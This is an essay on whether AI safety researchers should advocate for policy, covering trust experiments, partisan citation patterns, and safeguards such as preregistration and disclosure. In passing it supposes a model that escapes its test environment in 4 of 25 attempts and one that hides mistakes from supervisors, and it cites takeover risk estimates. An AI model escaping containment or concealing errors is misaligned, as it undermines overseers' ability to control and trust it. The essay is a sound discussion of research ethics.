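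Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure it would come. An organisation known for its neutrality therefore stands to lose more trust by taking sides than one that everybody considers partisan.

Zhang measured trust only once, immediately after people read the message, so the experiment doesn't show how long the loss lasted. It also doesn't show how much trust *Nature* lost in 2020, since many voters may never have heard about the endorsement.

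Partisanship also reduces trust in individual scientists. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) analysed the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics and found that 44% had expressed a political opinion on at least one of five contested subjects between 2016 and 2022. The researchers then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented scientists whose political posts were based on real ones, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000. The table compares each kind of scientist with a politically neutral one.

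| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Public's willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

Strongly Republican scientists did worst partly because they lost credibility with supporters of both parties. Democrats rated Democratic and neutral scientists about equally, so scientists with strongly Democratic posts lost credibility mainly among Republicans. Republican scientists similarly lost credibility in a smaller test with 135 journalists, but the journalists were mostly liberal.

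Alabrese and colleagues also tested economists who shared research on a politically charged subject without revealing their party. Republicans found them less credible if the research conflicted with their own views. A science arbiter who never recommends anything can therefore still lose credibility just by reporting a finding. The team also asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty for political posts, and the scientists expected a larger one than the experiment had found.

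### Why approval and a penalty can coexist

Surveys seem to contradict these experiments. In 2021, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues reported that most of the German citizens, American citizens and climate scientists they surveyed supported policy advocacy by climate researchers. Cologna also helped lead a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, published in 2025. On average, participants trusted scientists moderately (3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5). About half (52%) wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought scientists should not actively advocate for specific policies.

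One explanation is that survey respondents judge advocacy in general, so they can imagine a scientist who supports a policy they like. Participants in the experiments read about a specific policy, such as the nuclear power plant Dr Wilson wants, which they may oppose even if they approve of advocacy in general. German surveys show a similar gap between support for a general idea and support for its specifics. In April 2020, 81% of Germans agreed that political decisions about the coronavirus should rest on science, but *An anchor in troubled times* reports that they were more divided over whether scientists should get involved in politics.

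People can also approve of speech that lowers their opinion of the speaker. A voter may think that scientists have a right to endorse a candidate and still conclude that a scientist who does so is biased.

A third explanation is that a majority can approve while a minority reacts strongly. Suppose 80% of an audience supports Biden, and people react to the *Nature* endorsement as they did in Zhang's experiment. A pollster might well find that most of the audience approves of the endorsement, but average trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.08 standard deviations. About 89% of the audience would have to support Biden for the average to stay the same. An organisation that judges its advocacy by how many people approve will miss this loss of trust, which could matter greatly if the other party controls the legislature.

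Together, the experiments suggest that researchers lose little trust by recommending a policy that people like and don't associate with a party. They lose more when the policy is unpopular or intrusive, when they side with a party, or when the audience already disagrees, and one post can easily meet all three conditions.

### Politicians and officials as readers

Legislators may react differently from the public, because they have staff to read the research and opponents to defeat. Their citations give some idea of which research they use. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang studied about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from 121 American think tanks with a clear political leaning, and found that about 5% of the papers cited were cited by both sides.

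That figure exaggerates the division, because many papers have only one citation and so can't be cited by both parties. But if party made no difference, the share cited by both would still be 12% to 13%. Among papers with at least two citations, both parties in Congress cited 31%, compared with the 59% Furnas and colleagues would have expected. For think tanks, the figures were 21% and 51%.

Differences in subject explain only part of this. In two think tank papers on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on how a higher wage affects different groups, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost only research on jobs. Together they cited 62 scientific papers, and only one appeared in both. All 62 could be sound, which is the problem Sarewitz called an excess of objectivity.

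But a citation doesn't measure trust. A committee's staff may trust a paper but still leave it out because it would help the other party. The data also can't show that advocacy causes one side to ignore research, because they don't record whether the scientists who wrote a paper had campaigned for anything.

Papers that both sides cite tend to be older and unusually influential. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), these papers had on average 63 times as many scientific citations as a typical paper in their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one side cited. Computer science had particularly few shared citations, only 20% to 25% of the number expected if party made no difference, while economics had about half. The congressional documents stop at the start of 2021, so this low figure is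 weak evidence about today's research on frontier models. The age of shared papers may be a bigger problem for AI safety, because a test of one model can be out of date before both sides notice it.

Furnas says in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that "the more political a topic, the more partisan the science seems to be." If AI becomes a party issue, the parties could therefore share less evidence about it, whatever researchers do.

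A report's source matters as well as its subject. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) finds that congressional committees prefer think tanks on their own side, especially in the House of Representatives. In interviews for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research*, people who worked in the state's legislature said that partisan recommendations in bill analyses made the research less credible. One interviewee said that "just saying you're non-partisan doesn't make you non-partisan," and that staff assumed the Senate's research office would lean left because it answered to the political leadership.

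Officials don't seem to object to recommendations as such. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A regulator who has to write a rule needs somebody to suggest what it should say. The survey is somewhat reassuring for an evaluation organisation that wants to advise on audits, but the regulators were describing their own behaviour, and people often overestimate how fairly they treat opponents.

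### How much of this applies to AI researchers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust an AI researcher differently when the same finding comes with a policy recommendation, and existing polls cover other questions. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, about the same share as for the US military. The question was about building AI, so the answers don't show whom people would believe about its dangers.

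In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania compared Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People viewed AI scientists more negatively than the other two groups, partly because they worried about unintended consequences, but their opinions of AI scientists depended less on their politics. AI researchers therefore start with less goodwill than climate scientists, but fewer people have a partisan reason to reject what they say.

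Some findings from climate and COVID-19 probably carry over to AI. An AI researcher who endorses a presidential candidate would almost certainly lose trust among the other candidate's supporters, because that reaction doesn't depend on the scientist's field. METR or the UN panel would probably lose more trust by endorsing a candidate than a campaign group such as PauseAI would, because an endorsement from either would surprise people. If NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, endorsed a candidate, people might also lose trust in AI researchers who had no say in the decision.

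People probably dislike self-promotion by AI researchers too, and that dislike could hurt them more than it hurts climate scientists. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research in which the public trusted university scientists more than privately funded ones, whom people suspected of seeking personal gain. Many AI safety researchers work for AI companies, and others depend on a few wealthy donors. An audience might tolerate a recommendation from Ruth at her university but distrust the same one from an employee of Anthropic or Meta.

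It is much less clear which AI policies would have the effect that recommending nuclear power had for Dr Wilson, because party positions on AI are still unsettled. Senator Hawley, who pressed the question of developers' liability, and Trump, who has rejected most guardrails, are both Republicans. For now, recommending audits doesn't clearly signal a party, so the reassuring results from the climate experiments may be a fair guide. Recommending a pause is riskier, because it would affect products that people already use and the president has spoken against slowing down.

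This could change quickly. If one party adopts licensing as its policy and the other campaigns against it, a researcher who has supported licensing for years will look partisan without having said anything new. Even researchers who only publish tests could lose credibility, as happened to the economists who shared politically charged research. The super PACs' spending and the public quarrel over pace may push AI toward becoming a partisan issue.

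Another reason for caution is that the experiments showed people one message from a stranger or a journal, with nobody arguing back. In AI policy, officials meet the same few well-known researchers again and again. A good record could protect these researchers, since a senator who has found someone reliable for three years won't change her mind because of one newspaper article. But opponents can also collect all their statements and present them as a pattern.

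Ruth's finding would make a good test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four versions: the 24 hidden mistakes alone, the mistakes with an unranked list of policies, the mistakes with her support for licensing, or all of that plus her endorsement of a candidate who favours it. They would need about 800 readers per version, or 3,200 in total, to detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between two versions, and more to compare readers by party. They should also repeat the test with legislative staff, who would be much harder to recruit. They should ask both whether readers trust Ruth and other AI researchers and whether they believe that the model hid 24 mistakes. If people thought less of Ruth but still believed her number, her advocacy would have done little harm to the credibility of her evidence.

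## Whether AI safety researchers ought to advocate

A researcher may know that campaigning will cost her some people's trust and still think she ought to do it. The usual argument for such a duty in AI safety has four premises:

1. AI safety researchers have good grounds to expect grave harm from AI.
2. Better policy could greatly reduce that harm.
3. Too few other people will press for such a policy.
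4. The researchers' own advocacy would help more than it costs.

The argument also depends on the moral principle that people should help prevent grave harm when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Few people would reject that principle, so the dispute is mostly about the other premises.

The first premise depends on forecasts that experts disagree about widely, and a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% will probably reject it. But if she expects a pause in AI development to delay treatments for millions of sick people, by the same principle she ought to campaign against the pause. A general duty to advocate would therefore produce more advocates on both sides.

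### The debate among environmental scientists

Environmental scientists have argued about advocacy for a century. In 1914 the zoologist William Temple Hornaday complained that 90% of American zoologists stayed at their desks and did nothing to defend wildlife. Nelson and Vucetich (2009), in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*, collected the arguments on both sides, rewrote them as premises and conclusions, and assessed whether they were sound.

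They were not convinced by the three kinds of argument they found against advocacy: that it damages credibility, that it conflicts with the neutral and cautious nature of science, and that it takes time and may upset the agencies that fund research. They point out that the biologists E. O. Wilson and Jane Lubchenco campaigned without losing their scientific standing, whereas the chemist Linus Pauling lost credibility by making unwarranted claims for vitamin C. They argue that silence is rarely neutral, because it helps whichever policy the powerful already support. They accept that advocacy takes time, but reply that most duties do too.

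Nelson and Vucetich also reject a popular argument for advocacy, that because science and advocacy both involve values, scientists can't avoid being advocates and may as well accept it. They compare this to concluding that bats lay eggs because birds do and both can fly.

They accept the argument that scientists are citizens first, and that good citizens have a duty to promote, as well as they can, what they have good reason to think is right. Scientific work will only occasionally outweigh this duty. Scientists should advocate in a "justified and transparent" way, which means setting out their premises, including the value judgements, and using only arguments they believe are sound.

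One weak point is the premise about good citizens, which Nelson and Vucetich call uncontroversial. Someone who votes, pays taxes and fosters children seems to be a good citizen even if they never campaign for a law. Their answer on credibility also depends on defining scientific credibility as something only other scientists can judge. That definition leaves out whether senators, who vote on the bills, trust scientists who advocate.

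Their conclusion is also milder than it sounds, because they count assessing policies as advocacy, along with promoting and developing them. Pielke's honest broker would be an advocate by this definition. A researcher who compared four ways of regulating AI and recommended none of them could therefore satisfy the duty to advocate.

### Whether researchers know which policies would help

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a post by the director of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that people already know enough to reduce the risk from AI but governments lack the will to act. It cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated a 45% chance of an AI takeover if the world carries on roughly as it is, and 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19%, which lowers the estimated reduction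 in risk from 84% to 58%. The director says the exact numbers, which are only one forecaster's guesses, aren't the point.

A common objection is that knowing about AI models doesn't make someone an expert in policy. Ruth, the invented researcher, can measure how often a model hides its mistakes, but she can't infer from that how a licensing agency would behave after ten years of lobbying. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks hasty rules would lock in a bad approach and that the US government would administer them badly.

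Nelson and Vucetich reply that making policy takes many kinds of knowledge, so it would be unfair to exclude scientists for having only one. This is a good reason to let researchers speak, but it doesn't make Ruth's opinion of licensing any better than a lawyer's. CeSIA's director replies to Ball that if the risk of takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law. That argument works only for people who put the risk somewhere near 50%, which Ball doesn't.

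Research may also still be a bottleneck. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research for AI governance, argues that governments urgently need targeted research to carry out their current proposals. CeSIA's director replies that companies and governments aren't using what they already have. For example, the United States still doesn't require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, though its own AI action plan mentions the measure. SaferAI gave its highest risk management score, 35%, to Anthropic, but a company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would score 59%.

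Those scores support both sides. A company could gain 24 points without any new ideas, which supports the call for political will. No company now does what would earn the remaining 41 points, so researchers may still have to work out how to earn some of them.

### Counting researchers and advocates

The claim that too few people press for AI policy has the most quantitative evidence. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, counted the people working on AI governance in the United States. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff by the work they supervised or supported. He left out government employees, most professors,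 technical safety researchers and anyone who wanted to leave AI entirely to individual companies.

Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. He admits to making snap judgements about who works on AI governance, and he shares the list only with people he trusts, so outsiders can't easily check his sorting. He also left out his own centre's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. The table shows how much the ratio depends on such choices.

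| Assumption | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| The centre's ten staff count as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness | 182 | 66 | 2.8 |
| A quarter of the researchers are really advocates | 152 | 106 | 1.4 |

Green-Lowe considered the third possibility himself and thought it made little difference. The fourth is only an illustration, but the bigger problem is that job titles don't show what role someone plays. A think tank fellow who repeatedly writes papers urging Congress to license AI developers is an issue advocate, but the count includes that person as a researcher.

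Green-Lowe wants the ratio of researchers to advocates reversed because he thinks research helps only when other people act on it. Advocates persuade legislators, drafters write the proposals that advocates promote, and academic papers might help the drafters. He compares the field to a building crew with one carpenter and five surveyors, which will build very few houses however well it measures the land.

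The central job doesn't always need the most people; an operating theatre often has one surgeon and several people assisting. The ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't show whether the next person would do more good as an advocate or as a researcher. Even making the numbers equal would require about 73 researchers to become advocates. Green-Lowe thinks the best advocates are extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that such people are uncommon in research, which is a reason to hire new advocates instead of converting researchers.

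Green-Lowe's own meetings suggest that legislators often lack basic facts. Several congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and one representative didn't know that people can't just look inside a language model and see how it works. Researchers can explain these things without taking a position on any bill. Part of what Green-Lowe calls a shortage of advocates is therefore a shortage of science arbiters who are willing to travel to Washington.

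### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Over two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, endorsed about a dozen bills and persuaded three offices to change draft legislation. Its most ambitious proposal was a licensing system with independent audits.

A former employee blamed both the centre and its funders. The centre had hired too quickly, and disagreements about strategy contributed to two founding members leaving. The former employee also thought funders demanded more of advocates than of researchers, and estimated that less than 3% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. That estimate came mostly from public lists of grants, which leave out private ones.

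The closure alone can't show whether funders were biased against advocacy or had sensible doubts about one organisation. The former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much the centre had achieved, and at least one large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had supported it.

Since then, pressure for AI safety laws in the United States has grown, partly through well-funded groups such as Public First Action. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that 40 current members of Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and that the number has doubled about every five and a half months. The premise that nobody else will speak up is therefore weaker in Washington than when Green-Lowe made his count.

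It may still hold elsewhere. Of 97 senior meetings about AI at the European Commission in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader who checked the submissions with a language model found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar, which is still a small share but far more than the word search found. CeSIA's director accepted that the search was too narrow but maintained that fewer than 1% discussed extinction or permanent human disempowerment.

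### Being effective and being honest

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind". He said that as scientists, researchers owe people the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat. As human beings, they also want to prevent disasters, which takes media coverage, and the media want simple, frightening statements. He said each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

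Critics often left out that last sentence when they quoted Schneider's explanation of how soundbites affect scientists. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted him as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", which he had never said. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* reports Schneider's claim that the passage about scary scenarios was a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media.

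Schneider suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing longer articles and books for people who want the caveats. This is good advice for reaching careful readers, but a senator with only five minutes won't read the longer works.

People working on AI policy are often tempted to sound less worried than they are. CeSIA's director describes a joint submission by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international red lines on AI. The submission named no specific risk, because the organisations feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole thing. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, declined to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA had also removed the page about risks from its own website, which its director now considers a mistake. Officials learn as little about what the signatories believe from a submission that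 leaves out the risks as from one that exaggerates them.

### Costs to colleagues and to judgement

In *Beyond advocacy*, Garrard et al. (2016) call it a misconception that advocacy harms scientific credibility. The experiments on trust support this claim when the policy is popular and non-partisan, but not when a scientist takes a side in an election. Lackey worries more about the long run and doubts that science can stay independent and credible once policy preferences are built into it.

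Researchers also partly share their credibility, so an advocate's mistake can harm her colleagues. Suppose that Ruth gives a dramatic interview that wins support worth 10 units of good, but she overstates her results and loses 2 units of credibility, while 60 colleagues lose 0.2 units each. The interview looks worthwhile to Ruth, who counts a gain of 8, but the field as a whole loses 4 (10 − 2 − 12 = −4). If she had described her results accurately and won only 6 units of support, with no harm to anyone's credibility, both totals would have been 6, which is better for the field but worse for Ruth. The objection therefore applies mainly to careless advocacy, though a researcher deciding alone has little reason to consider her colleagues' losses.

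Advocacy can also affect the advocate's own judgement. At a Stanford seminar in 2001, Schneider said that being an advocate "is not cost free" and might bias how a scientist presents information. Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* also reports his complaint about "courtroom epistemology", in which nobody feels obliged to make the opponent's case. He advised advocates to let colleagues point out their biases, to label speculation clearly and never to use fear as a tool. Relying on colleagues may not work well in AI safety, because they often share the researcher's worries and have the same funder.

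Nelson and Vucetich compare the scientist to a judge, who can rule on a case and remain impartial by being ready to change the ruling if somebody finds a mistake. Ruth could meet that standard after five years of campaigning for licensing, but changing her mind would embarrass her publicly and let down her allies. Researchers who never campaign also get attached to their theories, though they can usually abandon one more easily.

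Some researchers also doubt that campaigning is the best way to influence policy. Good research can convince more influential experts, and one supporter as eminent as Yoshua Bengio may achieve more than many full-time advocates. Green-Lowe replies that the first eminent supporter transforms a debate, while the tenth mostly adds to the count in a survey. He is probably right about the tenth, but research also gives the first supporter evidence and arguments to present.

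The evidence that advocacy works is mixed. CeSIA's director cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that advocates must repeat themselves. The same result could also be a reason for them to do something more useful. Advocates have a better example in Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together a cross-party group of MPs who signed a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

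According to Schneider, if scientists stay silent, somebody less qualified will explain the science instead. That is a strong reason for researchers to talk to legislators about their findings, but a weaker reason to recommend a law, since plenty of other people are qualified to do that.

### Three ways to divide the work

Pielke lets each scientist choose a role, and Nelson and Vucetich similarly expect scientists to contribute according to their abilities. This suits people's different talents, and nobody has to campaign. But if everyone chooses separately, nobody is responsible for the overall mix of roles, and a researcher like Ruth can easily ignore the harm her interview does to her colleagues.

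Organisations can specialise instead. The Ecological Society of America was already divided over activism when it formed in 1915, and Brussard and Tull recount that the conflict led a faction to form The Nature Conservancy in 1951. The director of CeSIA sees a similar place for "inside voices and outside voices" in AI policy, because international institutions are reluctant to include pure advocacy groups in their discussions. With separate organisations, an official knows what to expect from each. But as with the comparison between public debate and a trial, the arrangement also needs somebody to make the opposing case. Separating the groups also won't reassure anyone who notices that they share a donor.

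The third answer is that a researcher's role should depend on the question. Schneider wanted scientists to tell audiences that "what to do" is a value choice, while "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions. Ruth would then act as an arbiter when she answers questions about her measurements, and as an open advocate when she says how much risk society should accept. This fits AI policy well, because factual and value questions come up in the same debate. It is harder to apply to a question such as whether licensing would prevent accidents, which is factual but outside Ruth's expertise. She should probably say so and suggest somebody who has studied regulators. Listeners may also fail to notice when she changes roles, as Bengio's audiences sometimes have with him.

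### A discovery six days before a vote

Suppose Ruth, an AI safety researcher, finds that a new model escaped from its test environment in 4 of 25 attempts. Nobody has repeated her experiment, and in six days Parliament will vote on a bill that would require outside tests before a model's release. Publishing before the vote may help the bill, and waiting may help its opponents, so she can't stay neutral by choosing when to publish.

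If each researcher chooses a role, Ruth could send the result to a journal and hear back in four months or call the bill's sponsor that afternoon, but being free to choose doesn't help her decide which to do.

If organisations specialise, Ruth's evaluation organisation would tell the developer and the government's security officials about the finding first, then send it to every party at the same time and leave the campaigning to others. This works well unless a friendly campaign group hears about the finding early. But a legislator might call to ask whether the tests in the bill would have caught the problem. A strict rule against discussing legislation would stop the person who knows most from answering, even though the question is factual.

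If a researcher's role depends on the question asked, Ruth can answer. She can tell all the parties that she tested one model, and that 4 escapes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 36%. She should also find out whether the developer's own tests had caught the problem, because if they had, the case for outside tests would be weaker. If a legislator asks how she would vote, she can say that she would support the bill because she considers an escape worse than a delay, and that a colleague who accepts her numbers might vote against it.

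This seems the best of the three answers, but it takes a lot of self-control when reporters are calling. The researcher's organisation can help by deciding in advance who hears about such findings and in what order.

The duty argument is also a stronger reason to report the finding than to make the recommendation, because hundreds of other people can tell parliament how to vote, but only Ruth can tell it about the 4 escapes before Wednesday. If she keeps quiet, the legislators will vote without knowing about them.

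## Preregistration, disclosure of aims and other safeguards

Ruth's organisation could decide who hears about a dangerous finding before anyone knows whose case it will help. Several safeguards for research apply the same idea to earlier decisions, such as what to measure and whether to publish the results. Others let outsiders check the work, or learn the researchers' aims and allow for them.

### Committing to a plan

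Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. They usually file the plan on a website that dates it, such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, so anyone can later compare it with the paper.

Preregistration blocks a common kind of selective reporting. Suppose Ruth wants to know whether a model hides more mistakes when its instructions mention a deadline, and in fact deadlines make no difference. If she writes 20 versions of the instructions and runs an independent test of each at the usual 5% significance level, she has about a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive to publish. The chance rises quickly with the number of versions she tries.

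| Versions tried | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

If Ruth registers one version and reports that one, the chance of a false positive is 5% again. She could also register all 20 and use a significance level of 0.25% for each, which keeps the overall chance just under 5%. Twenty versions of one prompt would probably give related results, so the actual chance is somewhat lower than the one in the table. But she can also vary the model, the settings and the grading, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

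*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much the choice of model, instructions and question can affect a result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, a human bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. Her simulation covered 2,430 combinations of these choices and other details. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as proof that the finding was robust.

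Preregistration doesn't affect the choice of question. A researcher can register and honestly carry out ten studies of how models hide mistakes without testing a simple program that might catch those mistakes. Preregistration also doesn't normally cover the press release, so a registered finding that a model hid its mistakes in 12% of cases can still appear under the headline "AI deceives its supervisors".

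Medicine has the longest experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered its outcomes in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had registered, and two (8%) found such a benefit.

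Kaplan and Irvin warn that this doesn't prove registration caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to improve on it, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They could largely rule out some other explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed.

More persuasively, 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the 25 could have reported a success, close to the old rate.

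### Publishing whatever the result

Preregistering a study doesn't stop a journal from rejecting it because the result is dull. With a registered report, the journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

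The difference may exaggerate the format's effect, because researchers might choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. But psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time. Vaccaro cites a large project that repeated published psychology studies, in which 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats had significant results.

Registered reports remove the reward for a positive result for both journals and researchers. Like preregistration, they do little to constrain the choice of question or the press release, and they are slow. If reviewers take four months to approve Ruth's plan, the model she wants to test may be out of date before she starts.

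Organisations that publish their own reports, such as METR and Palisade, can commit to publishing null results. Outsiders can't check that promise unless they know which studies an organisation has started, so the organisation also needs to publish a list of those studies with the date each result is due. The list would stop an organisation from withholding a reassuring result unnoticed, but it wouldn't help with studies that nobody starts because the answer might be unwelcome. A null result can also mislead people if the study was too small to detect an effect.

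### Releasing prompts and transcripts

If researchers release their prompts, code and transcripts, outsiders can repeat the experiment or grade the same answers again. This makes it much harder to misquote a model or miscount its failures.

Palisade follows a demanding version of this procedure, which Volkov explains using the chess study. When Palisade runs an experiment, an outside provider records every exchange with the models, so Palisade can't alter the record. The staff store all the data and every change to the scoring in one shared archive. Software builds the charts and the paper directly from that archive, so the paper can't include a number that isn't in it. If a chart shows 13%, a reader with access can trace it to the individual scores, assigned by a person or a language model, and from there to the original transcripts.

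Volkov borrowed the approach from social science, where researchers sometimes lose their jobs after investigators find inconsistencies in such records. He says that many AI papers come without their code and data, and that researchers commonly publish only selected transcripts. He is describing his own team's work, but a sceptic could test his account by asking for the records behind a figure in a Palisade paper.

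These records show that a result happened, but they don't necessarily show how long the researchers searched for it. Vaccaro makes this point about open code, which lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show which prompts and models the researchers tried and abandoned. Readers could count the abandoned attempts if Palisade's outside log included them and Palisade released the whole log.

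Some transcripts, such as a model's instructions for growing a virus, are too dangerous to release, and others contain a developer's secrets. An outside expert could check both kinds in private, although the public would then have to trust the expert.

### Opponents and separate staff

Researchers can also ask an opponent to review their work. Before she starts, Ruth could show her plan to an engineer who opposes licensing. He could then grade the borderline cases alongside her, and she could publish his comments on the final report unedited. An opponent is more likely than an ally to notice a missing policy option or a loaded word. The forecasters who spent eight weeks arguing about AI risk in 2023 learned to summarise each other's case well, though hardly anyone changed their mind.

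The value of having an opponent review a report depends on who is chosen. An organisation could pick a weak critic, or one who shares its mistaken assumptions. A determined opponent could also delay an embarrassing report with repeated objections, so the reviewer needs a deadline and shouldn't have a veto.

Separating research staff from policy staff protects researchers from pressure within their own organisation. Accounting offers a precedent. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes how accounting firms sold profitable consulting services to Enron and WorldCom while auditing both companies. The firms could have lost that business by giving an unfavourable audit, and regulators later made firms separate the two activities.

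In an AI safety organisation, the researchers would control the grading and the publication date, and the policy staff would see the results when everyone else did. A lobbyist couldn't ask Ruth to leave out the 21 cases that reviewers caught with the logs. Ruth would still know which bill her colleagues supported, though, and the two teams would probably share a director and a donor. The separation also has a drawback, because policy staff often know which facts legislators lack. They could suggest questions to the researchers in writing and publish the suggestions.

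### When disclosure makes advice worse

In a disclosure of aims, researchers state which policies they or their organisation want, alongside the usual statement of funding. This should allow readers to discount biased advice, but experiments on financial conflicts of interest suggest that people don't discount it enough.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can even make advice more biased. Cain describes the experiment in his dissertation, which has the same main title. In the experiment, 147 students either estimated the value of jars of coins or advised the estimators, who saw each jar only briefly from a distance. The estimators and some of the advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while the other advisers earned more when it was high.

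| Advisers' incentive | Average advice (average true value: $18.16) |
|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 |

The advisers also wrote down what they privately thought each jar was worth. Their advice exceeded their private estimates by about $3 when their conflict was undisclosed and by over $7 when it was disclosed. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough, and their estimates were less accurate with disclosure than without it.

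Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. The advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel entitled to mislead people who have been warned.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on people to follow advice. In a later experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers gained if people chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended that lottery, 52% of people followed the advice if the advisers hadn't disclosed their interest, compared with 81% if they had. People trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it. They resisted better when they could choose in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

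Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when people can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. They argue that in real life, conflicts of interest often bias people who sincerely want to be objective. Cain is defending his own earlier experiments, but the argument fits AI safety well. If Ruth wants a licensing law and counts a borderline case as concealment, she probably believes she has graded it correctly.

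None of these experiments tested the disclosure of political aims, and some of the effects may be weaker in a legislature. Legislators usually decide later and away from the adviser, so they should feel less pressure to agree. The advisers' sense of entitlement is more worrying. A campaigner who has just announced her support for a bill may feel free to leave out the evidence against it, since everyone knows which side she is on. Disclosure therefore works better alongside safeguards that let people check the evidence.

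### A null result from a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that used several of these safeguards. It tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus, a politically sensitive question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked with harmless materials in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

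The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted before the participants started. They registered the full analysis plan after the trial had begun but before the analysts knew who had used AI. They also disclose several changes. After the trial, for example, they cut the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants too little DNA. They also replaced the registered statistical test, which was unsuitable for so few successes. They made both changes before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't easily have chosen the changes to favour one side.

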